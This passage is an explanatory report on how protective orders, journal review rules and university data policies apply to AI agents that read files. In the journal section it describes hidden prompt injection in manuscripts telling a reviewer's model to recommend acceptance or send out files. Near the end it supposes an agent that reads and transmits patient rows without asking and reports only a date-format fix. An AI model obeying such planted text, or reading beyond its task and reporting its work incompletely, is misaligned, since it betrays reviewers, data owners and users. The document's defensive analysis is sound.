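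On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results. In New York, Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors read about 31 documents recording Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Heppner, a business executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to outline a defence strategy. His lawyers hadn't suggested it, though he later shared the results with them. Rakoff gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026). He found that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties. He also found that the documents were not his lawyers' work product, because Heppner had acted on his own.

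In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. Warner was representing herself in an employment case. Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons" and noted that the defendants had no evidence that Warner had uploaded marked documents.

The rulings differ partly because the two protections end in different ways. Sharing a privileged communication with any outsider generally ends the privilege, but work product, the ground on which Warner won, stays protected unless it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. Who prepared the material also mattered. The federal civil rule protects material prepared by a party or its representative, and Warner was acting as both. Rakoff took the work-product doctrine's purpose to be protecting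 lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had no part in preparing the documents.

Morgan's judge followed *Warner*, and so did a Texas court in June 2026. A New York state court also protected a self-represented litigant that month by blocking a subpoena to OpenAI for his entire ChatGPT account. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls *Heppner* the "lone outlier" and attributes the tension between the rulings more to different circumstances than to a genuine split.

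The judges disagree about the law as well as the facts. The litigant in the Texas case, Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital, had lawyers, as Heppner did, but still won because the Texas rule protects material prepared "by or for a party". Rakoff had also expressly disagreed with an earlier civil ruling that work product need not come from a lawyer. So in Rakoff's court, the Texas reasoning might not protect a client who has a lawyer.

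*Heppner* could be even harsher for someone using an agent. In a footnote, Rakoff said that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic. Heppner supplied the information himself, but one can infer that a client who connects a folder containing her lawyer's letters might lose the privilege in a letter she never chose to share. A business contract that forbids the AI company to train on her data or disclose it would help her, because Rakoff relied partly on the privacy policy.

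### Does opening a file count as submitting it?

The owner of the folder of 200 files might now be in a lawsuit, with three files that her opponent has marked "CONFIDENTIAL". If she asked an agent to sort the invoices, it could open those three along the way. The Colorado order does not discuss agents, but a Kansas court has ruled on a similar arrangement under a different order.

Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports on Airbnb v. Tillman, a trademark case in which the defendant, Alan Tillman, represented himself. The protective order said that a party who "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool must first certify in writing that the material can be deleted, that unauthorised people cannot reach it and that the environment is secure. Tillman kept Airbnb's files on his own drive and gave a Codex project permission to read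 them without certifying any of this. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded." Airbnb had also used the word "uploading" when it reminded him of the procedure.

On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them. She permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move it to where his tools could not access it, and awarded Airbnb its expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. Wieland refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had written with it.

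The ruling matches how Codex works, because Tillman's files stayed on his drive but Codex sent the provider the text of any file it read.

The timing of the breach is less clear. Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report, so his case involved more than access. But at a hearing in September, Wieland said that giving Codex access to all the documents was submitting them "under any read of the English language". On that view, the litigant breaches such an order when she connects the folder, even if the agent never opens the three files. Tillman can still ask the district judge to reconsider, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow the ruling.

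Other orders use different verbs. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* quotes a Minnesota ban from 2025, and EDRM's *A.I. Protective Order Again* (2026) quotes a New York order from June 2026.

| Case | What the order restricts | Does it cover an agent opening a marked file? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiorito (Minnesota) | "upload or otherwise disclose" | Probably, by inference |
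| Morgan (Colorado) | "input, upload, or submit" | Probably, by inference |
| Tillman (Kansas) | "submit" | Yes, the court ruled on it |
| Orechovesky (New York) | "load, import, submit, or otherwise transfer" | Probably, by inference |

There is a strong case that the Colorado order covers files an agent opens. Its clause uses the word "submit", as the Kansas order does, and the text of an opened file becomes part of the prompt, which makes it an input in the ordinary sense. Both drafts that the Colorado judge rejected would have fitted agents better. V2X's covered software that would "allow access to" confidential information, and Morgan's covered tools used for its "storage, processing, review, or analysis". The judge rejected them for reasons unrelated to these verbs, so a litigant would have only a weak argument that the judge chose narrower ones on purpose.

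### Which connected services are recipients?

The model's provider is a recipient under any reading. A company that hosts the provider's servers probably falls under the exception for third parties essential to the service, as long as it has accepted equivalent obligations.

None of these rulings settles how the orders apply to services that a litigant connects herself. The second condition limits what the *provider* discloses. If the agent copies a line from a marked contract into a web search, or passes it to an add-on that the litigant installed, the provider has arguably disclosed nothing, because software acting for the litigant sent the text. She would then be responsible under the order's general ban on disclosure. If the add-on runs its own AI model, the AI clause would also apply to that model's provider, and she would need a second contract that meets all the conditions.

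The cautious approach is to treat every service that can receive text from the agent as a recipient, and to disconnect any without a suitable contract, since the agent doesn't need them to sort invoices.

A litigant who runs a model on her own hardware does not send documents to an outside recipient. The Colorado clause might still exclude her, because it requires a contract with "the AI provider" and she may not have one. A judge would probably accept that she had met the clause's purpose, but she would be wise to ask first.

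### Can she delete what the agent stored?

The ban on training is the easiest condition to meet, since business contracts commonly include one. A consumer account with training switched off is less certain to meet it, because the clause requires a contractual prohibition and a setting may not count as one.

The words "storing or using inputs to train" probably prohibit only storage for training. If the provider could store nothing, the judge would have had little reason to require deletion on request. Very few products would meet a ban on all storage.

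The order requires a litigant to have the right to get data deleted on request. She may not have that right if her AI provider keeps data for a fixed period, as Anthropic does, unless her contract overrides that period. Boehning and Toal (2026), in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials*, warn that clawing information back from public AI platforms can be "virtually impossible".

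Tillman told Airbnb that he could erase his own case folder and saved outputs, but could not certify what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems. The Kansas order required him to certify that he could delete everything. The Colorado clause is easier to comply with because it requires a contractual right to deletion and documents proving that right, which a litigant can obtain without seeing the provider's backups. She still has to trust the provider to carry out the deletion.

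The Colorado deletion term also covers only the provider, and none of these rulings addresses agent memory. Transcripts and memory notes on the litigant's own computer would fall under the order's general limits on disclosure, and she can delete them if she knows where they are. But a memory note that summarises a settlement agreement marked "CONFIDENTIAL" does not carry that mark, and the agent may load it months later while working on something else.

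A litigant who promptly deletes everything may lose the only record of what the agent read. Lee and colleagues report that the Texas court in Tate ordered a litigant to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. A litigant who had given an agent access to a folder would have to compile that list from the agent's transcripts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a federal judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete set of those prompts.

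Federal prosecutors have begun asking for such records too. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports on a Justice Department memo of 3 December that tells them to consider whether a company can give a reliable account of its AI's actions. The memo singles out zero data retention, which a litigant under a protective order might otherwise choose first. It creates no new legal duties and doesn't concern protective orders, but a company could easily face both demands. The company could meet much of each by logging which files the agent opened and when, but not their contents.

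## Journal rules on unpublished manuscripts and on declaring AI use

A researcher who reviews a paper for a journal holds someone else's confidential document, much as a litigant does. But no judge supervises her, and the authors often don't know who she is. Journals depend on her to follow their rules and to report her own use of AI. Agents cause different problems for the rules on confidentiality and the rules on disclosing AI use.

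### What reviewers may not upload

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under *Use of AI by Reviewers*, a reviewer must follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI to help with a review, and she should tell the journal if she uses it. Her duty of confidentiality "may prohibit the uploading of the manuscript" to AI tools that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the journal explicitly permits it. A separate section, *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, is slightly stricter because it requires her to ask permission whatever the journal's policy is.

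Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, updated its rules in June 2026 and leaves less room for judgment. Its *Generative AI policies for journals* bar reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript to an AI tool. Reviewers may use AI to improve the wording of their report or to search for background literature, but only with a "private" tool, one that does not keep, reuse, share or learn from what they enter. The upload ban covers private tools too, because Elsevier regards uploading a manuscript as sharing unpublished research with a third-party system. That reason doesn't apply to a model running on the reviewer's own computer, but the ban has no exception for one.

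*Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), a guide for Elsevier's reviewers, covers pasting as well as uploading. Panda suggests that reviewers ask themselves whether they are certain they are not sharing any text, data, figures or findings from the manuscript. Meeting this standard is hard even with a chatbot, because a useful review discusses the paper's findings. A reviewer who wants AI to polish her report must first remove much of its substance.

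The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, goes further and bans generative AI from grant review. Under NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), reviewers may not use AI to analyse applications or write critiques, or upload or share "content or original concepts" from an application with online AI tools. They sign an agreement to this effect before the review meeting. NIH may make an exception for accessibility technology if the reviewer tells an official beforehand. NIH (2026) repeated the ban on using generative AI for critiques in a list of reminders from May 2026.

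Other organisations use different verbs for what they prohibit. According to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, the medical journal JAMA forbids anyone to *enter* manuscripts into external AI platforms. The Embassy of Good Science's *Responsible use of AI in peer review* reports that the American Chemical Society treats *sending* manuscript content to an AI tool as a breach of confidentiality. "Sending" fits agents best because it applies whether the user or the agent chose the file.

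### A manuscript in the folder

Suppose one of the three confidential files in the folder of 200 is a manuscript the folder's owner has agreed to review. She has not used AI for the review and doesn't intend to. When she asks her agent to sort the invoices, the agent opens the manuscript to find out what the file is and sends the text to the provider.

In everyday language, she has not uploaded anything. The Kansas judge in Tillman's case held that giving an agent access to files amounted to submitting them, but the judge was interpreting a court order, and a journal editor might not read "upload" as broadly. NIH's term "sharing" fits the case better. Elsevier's stated reason also suggests a breach, because a third party's system received unpublished research.

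The rules about using AI don't help the journal much here. ICMJE requires permission for AI that helps with a review, and NIH bans AI from the analysis and the critique, but the reviewer used AI to sort invoices. Elsevier asks reviewers to declare any AI they used in preparing their report, so she can truthfully declare none, and the journal never learns that the manuscript left her computer.

ICMJE also gives reviewers a broader duty of confidentiality, which applies even if they upload nothing. They should keep manuscripts and the information in them strictly confidential, must not retain them for personal use, and should destroy their copies after submitting the review. If a reviewer has used an agent to read the manuscript, deleting the PDF would not be enough, because copies may remain in the agent's transcript and with the provider.

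She could reply that her provider's contract forbids training on the manuscript or disclosing it, so it is still confidential in every way that matters to its authors. This argument is reasonable under ICMJE's wording, which restricts uploading where confidentiality "cannot be assured", but it fails under Elsevier's, which does not allow even a private tool to have the manuscript.

Journal editors have a stricter duty of confidentiality than reviewers. ICMJE tells editors not to reveal even that a journal has received a manuscript, except to its authors and reviewers. An agent could breach this duty just by listing the files in an editor's folder, since a file name like "Okafor_second_revision.pdf" reveals both an author and the stage of review.

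Reviewers can avoid most of this problem by keeping manuscripts somewhere their agents cannot reach. A journal could require this with a small change to its rules, forbidding reviewers to give an AI tool access to a manuscript as well as to upload one. Connecting an agent to a folder that holds the manuscript would then break the rules, and the reviewer would know that before the agent started. Elsevier's policy mentions AI agents, but only in the section for authors.

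### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

A manuscript may contain hidden instructions for the reviewer's AI tool. For example, an author can use white letters on a white page to tell any language model that reads the paper to recommend acceptance. This is indirect prompt injection, as with the job applicant's CV.

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) traced how four computer science societies had revised their AI policies since 2023. They found few changes, but these included sanctions for prompt injection. Neither ICMJE's section on reviewers nor the NIH notice mentions it.

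A separate rule on hidden lines may still be needed where a journal bans reviewers from uploading manuscripts to a model. The ban keeps a hidden line from influencing reviewers only if they obey it, and it does not cover the publisher's own software. Elsevier's staff use AI tools for technical and integrity checks on submissions, and a hidden line could target those tools instead. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) of AI systems that carry out research, lists reviewing agents that can withstand prompt injection among the field's open problems.

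Sanctions also depend on someone finding the line. A reviewer whose chatbot follows it may not notice. If she does, she can report the author only by admitting that she gave the manuscript to a chatbot, and if the journal forbids this, she has a good reason to keep quiet. Journals would do better to search the extracted text of every submission themselves.

A line asking for a favourable review would have little effect on an agent sorting invoices, but a line telling it to send out other files could still do harm.

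### The case for permitting AI in review

Elena Vicario, who directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, argues that journals should stop imposing blanket bans on AI in peer review. In a 2026 guest post for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Vicario points out that publishers already use AI to look for manipulated images, plagiarism and signs of organised fraud. Reviewers also quietly use it to summarise manuscripts or check statistics. Submissions keep rising, and a survey of more than 3,000 researchers by IOP Publishing found growing fatigue among reviewers. In Vicario's view, a ban doesn't remove AI from peer review, and editors lose the chance to see how reviewers use it.

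Vicario would permit AI under these conditions:

- Reviewers disclose their use, and journals don't penalise them for responsible use.
- Reviewers remain fully responsible for their reports.
- AI may help with summaries, language and structure, but may not replace a reviewer's judgment of novelty, significance or rigour.
- Reviewers don't upload manuscripts to tools without adequate privacy and data handling.
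- Editors can see, review and audit the use of AI.

One reader of the post asked which current tools, if any, meet the privacy condition, and the post doesn't name one. Another argued that if AI is useful for reviewing, journals should run it themselves before they call on volunteers, because otherwise they create more work for reviewers and more rules to enforce.

Manuscripts are better kept confidential when the journal runs the AI tool than when the reviewer does. The journal chooses one provider, signs the contract, and can give the tool a single manuscript and nothing else. Reviewers who have an approved tool also have less reason to use an unapproved one. Inez van Korlaar, Elsevier's head of generative AI policy, told Panda that the company is working on AI features for reviewers inside its own editorial systems.

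The privacy condition has the same gap as the bans because it applies only to what a reviewer uploads. The audit condition could help with agents, but only if the record includes the files the agent opened. Neither condition would cover the agent that opened a manuscript while sorting invoices, because its owner wasn't using it for a review.

### What authors have to declare

Authors can share their own manuscripts with an AI tool, so journals mainly ask them to disclose that they used one. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* recommends that journals require authors to disclose at submission whether and how they used AI to produce the work. Failing to disclose this may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Elsevier asks for a declaration that names the tool, gives the reason for using it, and confirms that the authors reviewed the output and take responsibility for the article. It exempts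 spelling and grammar checks.

Mohapatra and Pruthi looked for AI disclosure rules in the 2025 and 2026 editions of 65 leading computer science conferences, then used archived web pages to track changes to the policies of the societies behind many of them. They found that 35 conferences had a disclosure policy, and 29 of those policies borrowed closely from a society's. The societies had changed their policies between one and four times since early 2023, mostly in small ways. None specified what details a disclosure statement should contain.

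They then asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). The average was 2.95, but opinions varied widely. When asked what a disclosure statement should include, 71% chose a declaration of responsibility and 62% chose an account of human oversight. Fewer than half wanted the name of the model, which most templates ask for first.

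Mohapatra and Pruthi collected 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences and classified their contents with a language model, which they checked against human readers. They found statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

| Task | How necessary researchers consider disclosure (1–5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
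|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly declare using AI to polish their prose, which is the use readers care least about. This doesn't prove that they conceal other uses, because far more people polish prose with AI than generate synthetic data with it, and nobody knows how many of these papers used AI-generated data. It is harder to excuse that only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements included the declaration of responsibility that most respondents expected.

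Mohapatra and Pruthi also found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. A detection program classified the text as AI-generated. The statement includes every detail that respondents wanted, so it would pass a check for completeness, but it is unlikely to describe what 95 different teams did.

### Why a tool and a purpose are not enough

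Suppose an author declares that she used Codex to analyse her data. She might have asked it to correct one line of her own script, or she might have given it a folder and left it unsupervised while it decided which files to read, removed some rows, tried several statistical models and reported the one that worked. Her declaration would be accurate in both cases, but a reader needs to know which it was to judge whether to trust the result.

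The survey supports this distinction. When Mohapatra and Pruthi described a task in which the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, respondents rated disclosure about half a point more necessary. When the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely, the rating fell by almost as much. Yet under the policy Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend, whether disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional depends only on the task. Code that an author wrote with a few AI suggestions and code that an agent wrote overnight would both fall under "recommended". Their suggested template is better because it includes an explanation of how authors checked the AI's work.

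Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains that Elsevier requires authors to describe AI used in the research itself reproducibly in the Methods section, whereas help with the manuscript goes in the declaration. An agent can do both in one session, by analysing the data and then drafting the results, so the author has to divide the account of that session between two parts of the paper. It is also hard to see how a description could make the work reproducible when the same instruction may lead an agent to open different files the next time. Elsevier's advice to keep prompts, outputs and logs in case an editor asks for them is more useful for agents than its template.

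Authors also have to remember what the AI did. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) describe an experiment in which people who had written with AI help often could not tell, a week later, which ideas had been their own. They tested a form that drafts a disclosure statement from authors' answers to questions about each stage of their work. In the test, which had 31 authors, the form produced longer and more complete statements. It should help people recall how they used a chatbot. But an author can't recall a decision that an agent made without her, so she needs the agent's log to report it.

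### A checklist for research agents

Ding and colleagues asked what a reader would need to check an agent's work. They studied the papers and public materials for 24 systems that carry out research, most of them built on language models, and recorded what each team had disclosed. They turned five of these measurements into a checklist.

| What the team disclosed | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
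| Points where a human takes part | 88% |
| Code | 83% |
| How the team selected its reported results | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| How the team checked that findings were new | 38% |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat them. Ding and colleagues define a trace as the record of prompts, tool calls, models and outputs needed to reconstruct a run. They don't accept a screenshot or a selected transcript as a trace. They also propose three checklist items that they did not measure: where the baselines came from, whether the reviewer was independent of the system that produced the claim, and whether the team registered its hypotheses in advance.

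The 88% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it partly measures how teams designed their systems rather than how candid they were. The three systems that failed this item have no point at which a person steps in after starting them. The figures for selection and novelty are also uncertain. When a second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two classifiers agreed only 60% of the time on each of those items, compared with 90% on what the teams had released.

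The gap between code and traces is the most relevant finding for ordinary authors. A reader who has only the code can inspect the final program but not the attempts the agent discarded or the files it read. These teams study research agents, and authors who used an agent for only one part of a project are unlikely to publish more than they do.

### Two statements for one project

Suppose two researchers have surveyed 1,204 commuters. They ask Claude Code to analyse the responses and shorten their draft. A statement in the usual chatbot style might read:

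> We used Claude Code to help analyse the survey data and edit the manuscript. We reviewed its output and take full responsibility for the article.

A statement that takes account of what an agent does might read:

> From 3 to 5 November 2026, Claude Code had access to one project folder, with the web switched off. It opened 14 of the 22 files: the anonymised responses, the codebook, our earlier scripts and our draft. Anthropic processed their contents under our university's contract. The agent wrote and ran the analysis code, removed 37 responses as duplicates and fitted four regression models. We chose which model to report after seeing all four. One of us checked the 37 removals against the original data and reran the final script. Nobody checked the code for the other three models. The agent also shortened the discussion, which we then edited. We take full responsibility for the article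 and have kept the session log.

Both statements are true, but only the second gives a reviewer reason to ask about the other three models and look at the 37 missing responses. The researchers would have needed the session log to write the second statement.

The longer statement has drawbacks. It is at the upper end of the length that Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents generally preferred, which was a few sentences or a short paragraph. An author who admits that nobody checked some of the code may also fare worse than one who writes two vague sentences, unless the journal requires the same detail from everyone. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research in which people judged employees who used AI to be less competent than those who had help from a person. Journals could reduce the burden by printing a short version and putting the list of files and actions in a supplement.

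Publishing the whole trace would give readers more information, but the trace contains the text of every file the agent opened, including this project's survey responses. The researchers might offer editors a redacted copy instead. If the agent had also opened a manuscript that one of them was reviewing, she should tell that journal privately, because mentioning it in the published statement would reveal that she was the reviewer.

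## University rules for agents near research data

The researchers who surveyed commuters could let an agent read the responses because they had collected the data themselves. Many researchers work with data that belongs to someone else, such as a hospital or a government agency, and comes with conditions. Universities now have rules for agents that may work near such data, but most of these rules focus more on what an agent does than on what it reads.

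### Arizona's policy for shared research computers

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* covers everyone who uses the university's research clusters. These are high-performance computing (HPC) systems, made up of linked computers that many researchers share. Researchers store files on them and submit jobs, which are programs that wait in a queue until machines are free.

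Arizona defines agentic AI as software that can execute "system actions on behalf of a user". Its examples include running commands, submitting jobs, using the network, and creating, modifying, moving or deleting files, but not reading them. A researcher whose agent only reads files could therefore conclude that the policy doesn't apply to her, even though the list is open-ended. The omission makes sense given Arizona's main worry, that an agent might flood a shared machine with jobs or delete a colleague's data.

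Arizona's policy permits ordinary machine learning, chatbots, and coding assistants that suggest or edit code under supervision. An agent may also run commands that the user has reviewed and approved. The policy prohibits "autonomous AI workflows", in which an agent acts repeatedly without approval for each action until it reaches a goal. That definition nearly describes how agents normally work, so researchers may use them only if a person approves each action beforehand. Instructions in the prompt don't count as human oversight.

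This approval rule is easy to break by accident. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, a shorter web version of the policy, says that agents may not execute system commands without the user's explicit approval. Read literally, that includes "cat", which prints a file's contents. But the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a handbook page from an AI research institute at Harvard, explains that Claude Code runs "cat" and other read-only commands without asking, even in manual mode. An Arizona researcher could carefully review every request in manual mode and still break the rule.

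Users are responsible for everything an agent does under their accounts. Arizona bars them from giving an agent unsupervised authority to transmit protected or restricted research data, and lists such transmission among destructive actions such as deleting files. A cloud-based agent transmits any data it reads, so this rule arguably requires supervision every time one reads protected or restricted data, though Arizona doesn't say so.

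The University of Arizona's *Acceptable Use* protects data more effectively by barring controlled data from general HPC storage. Controlled data includes student records, export-controlled material and health records protected by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Arizona keeps HIPAA data on a separate cluster. An agent searching general storage can't read controlled data that isn't stored there, but the rule is less clear about a dataset with the names removed that a researcher received under a contract.

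Arizona's rule on credentials suits agents better than its rules on data. It bars passwords, private keys and access tokens from prompts and from "agent context", which also covers files the agent opens.

The policy also notes that agent activity can be difficult to reconstruct after an incident, but it doesn't require users to keep logs. It only asks them to help investigators afterwards, when the agent's transcript may already be gone.

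Purdue University permits more than Arizona does. Lentner (2026), a scientist at Purdue's computing centre, describes the centre's attitude in the talk *Hello Computer* as "Proactive engagement, not prohibition." But Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* is clearer than Arizona's policy about agents reading files. It warns that an agent may transmit whatever it can read to a model provider, and tells users to confirm that regulated data is on an approved system before an agent touches it. The centre routinely logs the applications people run and the contents of their job scripts, but it does not mention logging which files an agent opens.

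### Five universities compared

Most universities sort their data into classes by how much harm its exposure would do, and then decide which tools may handle each class. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, applies this method to agents in more detail than the others. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines* recommend the following limits:

| Type of agent account | Data it may receive from university systems |
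|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial account | Low-risk only |
| Account with contractual protections for Penn | Low- and moderate-risk, but no personal information or student records |
| Protected account that retains nothing | The same, plus moderate-risk personal information and student records |

Wharton does not allow any agent to receive high-risk data, whatever the contract. It also says users can't be expected to work out for themselves whether a product is suitable for anything above low-risk data.

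Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI*, the University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* and the University of Kansas' *AI Agents* are written mainly for users. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* mainly describes how its security staff review vendors.

| | Stanford | Vermont | Minnesota | Kansas | Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent can read by default | Often whatever the user can | Whatever the user's account can | May find and link to new data sources | The user's screen and whatever their login opens | Must never exceed what the user can read |
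| Permitted data | Moderate- and high-risk data only under an approved agreement | Protected data only with explicit approval | Restricted data only after a risk review | Avoid accounts with broad access to restricted or confidential data | Depends on the data class and the contract |
| Separate accounts | Yes, where feasible | University account, but not a separate one for the agent | No rule | University account for the recommended tool | Agents may not use a person's login session |
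| Human approval | Before external actions such as sending or deleting | Before high-impact actions | No rule for users | Watch the agent and stop it if necessary | Before each action |
| Logging | Know what the tool logs; limit its history | Record actions and watch for unexpected data access | No rule | No rule | Central logs, including categories of data accessed |
| Connected services | Restrict them; block risky ones unless approved | Review before linking | Security staff review them before use | IT reviews them in custom agents | Only documented connections that keep logs |

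The University of Vermont's default assumption is the most useful for a researcher, because it has her plan for the agent to read everything she can access. The university's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* also lists accessing data the user didn't specify as an example of behaviour to watch for. Most other universities' rules focus on agents' actions.

Stanford recommends a separate service account for an agent, which helps with inherited permissions. The university can limit that account to one folder, and its logs then distinguish the agent's reads from the researcher's. Stanford's advice to limit conversation history is harder to judge because it has the same drawback as a litigant quickly deleting an agent's records.

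Minnesota's security staff review a product again whenever its vendor changes it, including when the vendor releases a new model version. This is sensible, since an update can give an agent new abilities. But the reviewers can't know what will be in the folder that a researcher connects the following week.

Wharton proposes tracing each request through three logs, kept by the agent service, the connector and the system that holds the data. If a request appears only in the data system's log, someone has probably used an unapproved agent. The method works only if the data is in a university system that keeps logs. Wharton's guidelines exclude agent use that is "locally contained" and doesn't access multiple systems, so they may not cover an agent that reads a folder on a laptop, even though the agent sends the text to a provider.

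### "Entering" and "providing" data

Some of this guidance describes agents accurately but still words its rules for chatbots. Stanford warns that an agent may pull in an entire folder instead of a single file, but it tells users to "avoid inputting sensitive data" and to avoid "providing" moderate- or high-risk data to tools without an approved agreement. Vermont tells users not to "enter" confidential information into unapproved tools. Wharton quotes a Penn-wide rule about what people should not "input", though its own stricter version says that such data must not be "used with" an unreviewed agent.

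"Entering", like the journals' "uploading", may not cover files that an agent picks. "Providing" is better because it can reasonably include giving an agent access to a folder. Southern Methodist University's *Using AI Tools with University Data* removes most of the doubt by including "connecting, or otherwise providing" data to a service.

Harvard University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* say not to "enter" confidential data, including non-public research data, into publicly available tools. Harvard's Kempner Institute tells researchers not to "point a cloud agent at" such data unless their school has a suitable contract. The Kempner wording is the clearest of the university rules discussed here because it describes something the user does and can check before the agent starts.

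### Data use agreements

A university can set rules for its own data, but a researcher who uses data from outside also has to follow the supplier's rules. Dartmouth's *Data Use Agreement Guidance* defines a data use agreement (DUA) as a signed document that sets out what data are shared, with whom, and how the recipient may use them.

The university, rather than the researcher, often signs the data use agreement (DUA) for research data. The University of Florida's *New UF Acceptable Data Use Policy* (2026) requires an institutional signature on every research DUA and doesn't let departments sign their own. A researcher's agent could therefore put the whole university in breach. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters*, the policy of the group that runs Harvard's main research cluster, makes the account holder responsible if their agent leaks or copies data in breach of a DUA.

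Several data suppliers have explained how their terms apply to AI, though mostly with chatbots in mind:

- NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) says that researchers break their agreement if they share controlled genomic data with public AI tools "via prompts or other user interfaces".
- ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data* reports that since March 2026, people who download data from MIDUS, a US study of ageing, have agreed not to "upload" it to public AI platforms.
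- NSHAP's *AI Policy Statement* (2026), from another study of ageing, treats such uploading as redistribution of the data.

The most useful approach for agents comes from a policy that predates most of them, adopted by ICPSR (2024), a large archive of social science data. The policy classifies language models by what happens to data after they receive it. Nobody may give ICPSR data to a model that retains user input for any purpose. A model whose contract forbids retention may receive public-use datasets with ICPSR's permission. Only a model isolated from the internet may receive restricted data, and only under an approved security plan. These categories work equally well whether a person or an agent picked the file.

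They are also stricter than many researchers probably expect. Claude Code falls in the first category because Anthropic's standard terms for business customers include 30-day retention. If the agent opens even a public-use ICPSR file under those terms, the researcher has redistributed it without permission.

### One read in a project folder

Suppose a researcher has a folder with her analysis scripts and a file of admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients' records. She received the data through PhysioNet, an archive of medical research data. One of her scripts fails, and she asks Claude Code to fix it. The agent opens the script, finds that it loads the admissions file, and prints the file's first 20 rows to check the date format. It corrects the script and reports that the date format was the problem.

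The agent behaved as a competent programmer would, but it also sent 20 rows of hospital records to Anthropic. The agreement published by PhysioNet is short enough to check term by term:

| What she promised | Effect of the read |
|---|---|
| Not to share access to the data with anyone else | Probably broken |
| To take reasonable care over security | Arguable, since she started the agent in a folder with patient data |
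| To use the data only for lawful scientific research | Kept, because she was repairing research code |
| To report anything she finds that might identify a person | Hard to keep for rows that only the agent has read |

The first promise is the most serious. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says this promise rules out sending the data through an API, the kind of connection an agent uses to reach its model. The notice then sets conditions for people who use cloud services anyway: no retention, no training and no human review. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the agent's reading of the data fails even the more lenient one if her account has the standard 30-day retention. A zero-retention contract might not be enough either, because Anthropic makes an exception for its most capable models.

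She might not find out that Claude Code read the patient data, because it doesn't ask before reading and its final message mentions a date format but not the patients. The transcript shows what it read, but she has little reason to check it when the script works. Approval prompts can also mislead her. If she lets the agent run her script and it prints five rows when it fails, those rows go to the provider too, although she approved only a command.

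*AI-assisted coding*, written in March 2026 by rgbayrak, a developer of brain-imaging software, describes a real project that used three datasets. Two were open, and the third was under a data use agreement that forbids sharing with third parties. rgbayrak concludes that letting Claude Code see a file's contents is sharing with a third party, and that sharing even de-identified metadata could violate the agreement. The working rule is that the agent sees code but never the research data. If it needs to know how a dataset is organised, the researcher describes it, and tests run on invented data.

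Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* likewise recommends synthetic data. rgbayrak also uses ignore files and deny rules, settings that list what the agent should leave alone, but keeping restricted data out of any folder the agent can reach works even if the agent ignores those settings. The researcher with the admissions file would therefore move it somewhere the agent's account cannot open and run the final script herself.

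### Whether strict limits push people to personal accounts

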